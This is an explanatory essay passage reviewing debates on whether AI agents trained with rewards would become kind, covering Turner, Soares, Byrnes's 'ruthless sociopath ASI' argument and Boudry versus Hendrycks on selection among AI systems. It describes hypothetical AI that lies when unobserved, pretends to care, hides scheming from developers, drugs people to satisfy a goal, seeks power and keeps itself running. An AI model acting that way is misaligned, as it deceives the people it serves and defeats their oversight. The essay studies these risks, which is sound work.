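In July 2022, Turner had explained in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* why evolution would have had to work so indirectly. Suppose designers want an AI to value trees, and plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. Before training, they can't know which parts of its network will represent trees.

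The same problem applies to the genome. People learn most of their concepts in the cortex, which probably starts out random. The genome therefore can't encode a circuit that detects whether someone is thinking about their family or about cheating on a partner. It can only encode circuits that rely on signals arriving in predictable places. For example, nerve cells from the eye could feed an inborn detector for cute faces, which triggers a reward.

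Turner argues that an inborn circuit could not rely on the concept of a person forming in roughly the same place in every brain. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, yet blind people seem to care about others as much as anyone does. Turner concluded that evolution must rely on simple rewards and learning. He first put the probability that the genome can detect several interesting kinds of thought at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

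A reviewer of the essay thought this too confident, arguing that circuits for fear and other basic responses evolved long before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. This ties new concepts to old responses, so merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

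*The heritability of human values* (October 2022) criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes explain differences between people. But inherited differences in values don't refute Turner's argument. Genes could make smiles more rewarding for some people, who might then grow up more sociable without any gene for valuing friendship.

The fact that the friend's smile was rewarding to begin with is more important for artificial agents. An agent rewarded only for apples has no such starting point. Shard theory gives us reason to expect friendship from it only if other agents' happiness regularly coincided with getting apples, and if the resulting value lasted after the two stopped coinciding. The evidence that such values last is mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, but in CoinRun, adding a little variety to the training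 removed most of a similar mistake.

### Soares's four claims

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued against the hopeful view that an agent trained among others, and rewarded for treating them well, might adopt kindness as a goal of its own. One argument for this view is that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, presumably because people notice and avoid those who don't really care about them.

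Soares replies that an agent can get the benefits of kindness without being kind. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making it easier to form alliances and trust one another. A reputation for honesty could also make alliances and trust easier, as could a mind that others can easily read. The experiments support this claim well. Learners whose rewards gave no weight to how the other player fared have cooperated because their partners played tit for tat, because a bad reputation would mean less help, and because a partner could resist extortion.

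He also argues that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, such as how far to adopt someone else's goals, how long to be patient with them, and what counts as cheating. If a very different mind settled all of these in its own way, we might not recognise the result as kindness.

One reader objected to the word "unnatural" in the title, since kindness occurs often and reliably in nature, and suggested "Niceness is contingent" instead. The correction is fair, but kindness in many animals is little evidence that machines would be kind. Helpful animals all evolved, often under similar pressures, whereas machines come about in another way.

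Another reader pointed out that the details matter only if small differences in them have large effects, and asked for an argument that they do. The evidence from people suggests otherwise. People born blind never receive the rewards that seeing faces triggers in others, yet they still come to care about others, so human kindness can develop without at least one set of inborn rewards. Hand-written rewards have been much less reliable. Inequity aversion helped agents in one version of Harvest and badly hurt them in another.

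Soares adds that empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. If people understand others using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily become painful. But an AI might represent people in a quite different format from the one it uses for itself.

Yoshida and Man's agents had roughly this shared machinery, but they did little to help their partners until the designers linked the partner's energy to the agent's own drive. So an agent can understand another through itself and still not be moved to help. But the link took only one extra term, which suggests that a simple form of empathy doesn't require a human brain.

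Soares also worries about what happens when an AI starts to examine its own goals. Suppose it is kind only when it sees a smiling person in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or decide that the whole tendency is a mistake and remove it. Small differences in how it resolves such conflicts could greatly change how it behaves.

Reflection could strengthen or weaken an agent's concern for others. Soares himself describes someone who enjoys being snide about outsiders but has a slight doubt about it, and gives up the habit after thinking it over. Steven Byrnes agrees that reflection is a danger, but expects an AI without humanlike social feelings to change little when it reflects, because an agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. If that is right, an agent that already cared about people would try to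 preserve that concern. The agents in the experiments described so far can't inspect or rewrite their own goals, so their behaviour doesn't help to show what reflection would do.

### Rewards for sympathy and approval

Byrnes's main reply was that part of Soares's essay is about evolution, while the optimists are discussing what people learn during their lives. He thinks inborn rewards make most people kind, and that researchers who understood those rewards could adapt them for AI without copying them exactly.

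In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a single circuit, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four kinds of social reward. Which one you get depends on how you see the other person and whether they are thinking about you:

| You see the other person as | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
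| An enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The circuit is still a hypothesis. Its most distinctive feature is that a thought alone can trigger a reward. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel good now, though nothing around you has changed.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one you only know is nearby. If you felt bad only when you saw a spider, you would soon learn to close your eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain also learns to predict when the inborn detector will respond, and that these predictions feed into the reward. Thinking about a hidden spider would then feel bad too, because it has so much in common with a visible one.

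A predictor trained while a friend is in the room could likewise respond when you think about that friend later. This could avoid Turner's problem, because the genome doesn't need to specify where the concept of a friend will form, as long as it supplies a few direct cues and a system that learns what goes with them.

Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. He contrasts this with a robot whose designers secretly press a reward button whenever they notice it following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to be noticed following rules, because it loses no reward when it breaks them unseen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent did somewhat better, since its model of the caregiver's approval kept rewarding it after the caregiver had left. But that model scored only the agent's actions, whereas people can also feel ashamed of their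 motives.

Byrnes also holds that people unlearn a desire once it stops predicting reward, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner stopped helping. On this view, a friendship lasts only if something keeps rewarding it. Byrnes is therefore less optimistic than shard theory's supporters that values can outlast the rewards that first produced them.

Even the human rewards can lead to bad behaviour. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and you can relieve that feeling by looking away as well as by helping. You might also persuade yourself that the person is fine, or come to see them as unimportant or as an enemy. Sympathy alone could even lead you to secretly put antidepressants in an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval helps keep people from doing these things. He isn't sure it would restrain an AI, which might find cleverer ways to fool the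 people whose approval it wanted.

All of this depends on the claim that kindness rests on inborn social rewards rather than being something any good learner would work out. Warneken and Tomasello found that toddlers helped less after receiving toys for helping, which fits that claim. In Dahl and colleagues' study, the younger infants helped more when adults encouraged them, which shows that experience also plays a part.

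### The ruthless-by-default argument

In February 2026, Byrnes published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever doing so benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could do things like build innovative companies on its own over many years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right ones.
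2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are of this second kind.
3. A search for whatever achieves a goal will use any means that works. An AI that wants people to be happy might drug them, and one that learns it is bad to lie may learn only that it is bad to get caught.
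4. Today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people. Most people aren't ruthless, so these models aren't ruthless by default either.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Developers will therefore have to build superintelligence on consequentialism, by modifying language models or by replacing them.
6. Superintelligence will therefore be ruthless, unless someone discovers how to prevent it.

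The third step fits how selfish learners behave. They gave nothing in Hughes and colleagues' dictator game, and a standard Q-learner eventually exploits a partner that always cooperates. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent is a small example of an agent exploiting a badly specified goal. But agents helped others when designers included the others' gains in the reward. Byrnes expects such simple remedies to fail with a far more capable agent that can search for loopholes, and the existing experiments are too small to test this.

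#### Is ruthlessness really the default?

Several commenters objected that people also pursue goals, well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks people have social instincts because evolution specifically produced them, and that AI developers would have to do something similar. He thinks a solution probably exists, but the human example doesn't prove it, because raising a kind agent might require a human body and a human community.

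So "by default" means that nobody has added anything like those instincts. A critic could agree with that and still doubt that developers will leave them out. One commenter expected customers to refuse unsafe products, so that companies would learn to make each generation of AI safer. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes said that far more money and effort goes into making reinforcement learners powerful than into making them safe.

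Another commenter argued that training could favour real concern in the way human evolution did. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would do badly in the long run, because people are good at reading one another and keeping up the pretence takes effort. Developers would be able to read an AI even better, since they can inspect its internal workings and run the same situation many times.

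Byrnes answered that if caring is a good strategy, a ruthless agent can notice this and behave as a caring agent would. He doesn't think keeping two stories apart is hard, since people easily switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. Developers who found signs of scheming inside an AI and trained against them might only teach it to hide its thoughts. Much therefore depends on whether detection improves as fast as the ability to deceive, which we can't settle by argument.

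The second step also drew criticism, because Byrnes doesn't prove that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. He says that if another promising route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it, which is weak support for such an important step. One commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from surprise, which doesn't look like imitation or the ruthless pursuit of a goal.

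#### How much imitation preserves

Commenters also questioned whether a language model would lose its humanlike character as it became more capable. Developers could start from a model that imitates decent people, teach it to pursue goals the way a good scientist or entrepreneur does, and keep training its character as it learns. One commenter thought this approach had a more than 50 percent chance of producing AI that stays nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

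Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new information from people. By the end, they should have invented whole new sciences, as humans did between 30,000 BC and today. To do this, the models would have to decide which of their ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this takes some objective measure of success, or errors would pile up. As the models learned more from that measure, what they had originally learned from people would become a smaller and smaller part of them.

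The commenter replied that a learner's existing values affect what it learns. People interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about, and often end up more committed to it. If developers keep including character training, its share of all training need not shrink towards zero.

Experiments on language models don't yet show which view is right. Piche and colleagues' models stopped cooperating when trained on selfish rewards, as Byrnes would expect, but in Liu and colleagues' study the effects of further training varied between model families. Original discoveries by a language model wouldn't be enough to show who is right either, because Byrnes's test requires progress that continues for centuries without human input.

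Byrnes names some results that would count against his view. He would "definitely feel confused" if a company used no human data, trained a model by reinforcement learning from random initialisation, and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a language model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any human language. The agents trained from scratch so far have mostly behaved as he would predict, but they are far simpler than the systems he has in mind.

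### Does selfishness need evolution?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) traces selfishness to natural selection, which is fiercely competitive and tends to produce creatures that will destroy a rival if they can get away with it. An AI that never went through this process may have no wish to dominate anyone. Intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants, so two equally intelligent agents could have quite different aims, or none. Boudry quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who says that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

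This argument is weaker if selfishness means disregard for others. Perolat and colleagues' agents never went through selection, yet a reward that counted only their own apples was enough to make them shoot their competitors. LeCun and Boudry's claim is more plausible if it means that only evolution makes an agent value its own survival, or power for its own sake.

An agent might still protect itself to achieve something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is "dead". Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

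### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, selection needs individuals that differ, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. AI models already differ, new versions resemble older ones, and those that succeed in the market survive.

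Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI. He thinks they will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power. *AI and Evolution* makes the same case, arguing that a business that knows how to steal trade secrets without getting caught has an advantage over one that refuses on principle.

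Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders have rarely let aggressive ones breed. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry adds that fierce competition between companies can make their products safer if customers want safety, as happened with air travel, and that governments don't want weapons that turn on their owners. Still, he admits that breeding has changed animals only partly. After thousands of years of domestication, dogs still sometimes bite, and sheep still struggle when they are in danger.

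One weakness of the comparison with air travel is that plane crashes are obvious, while successful deception goes unnoticed. Suppose satisfied users make 3 more copies of an AI, but being truly helpful reduces that number by 1. A helpful AI then gains 2 copies. An AI that only pretends to help gains 3 if users don't notice and none if they do. If users notice with probability d, the pretender gains 3(1 − d) copies on average, so selection favours the helpful AI only when d is above 1/3. If being helpful reduces the number by 2, d must be above 2/3. Breeders can therefore produce kind AI only to the extent that they can distinguish it from AI that pretends to be kind.

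Competition between teams of AI agents might also favour agents that help their teammates, much as selection on a group's total score favoured reward networks that led agents to cooperate in Wang and colleagues' work. Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes leads to cooperation, as it did in ants, but doubts that AI development will provide the conditions for it.

Even if competition between groups did teach agents to help others, they would learn to help their own team, which might not include people. Price-setting programs that learn to cooperate with each other, for example, do so at their customers' expense. Competition between groups would favour kindness towards people only if a team's success depended on how well the people around it were doing.

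Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems might well come to want dominance and resist being switched off if they reproduced without human control and competed to survive. In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to copy, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. They warn that AI capable of evolving could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry responded in Quillette that we are further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

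Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on competition either causing people to lose control over which AI systems are copied or favouring traits people can't detect, while Boudry and Friederich's depends on people keeping that control and using it to choose safe ones.
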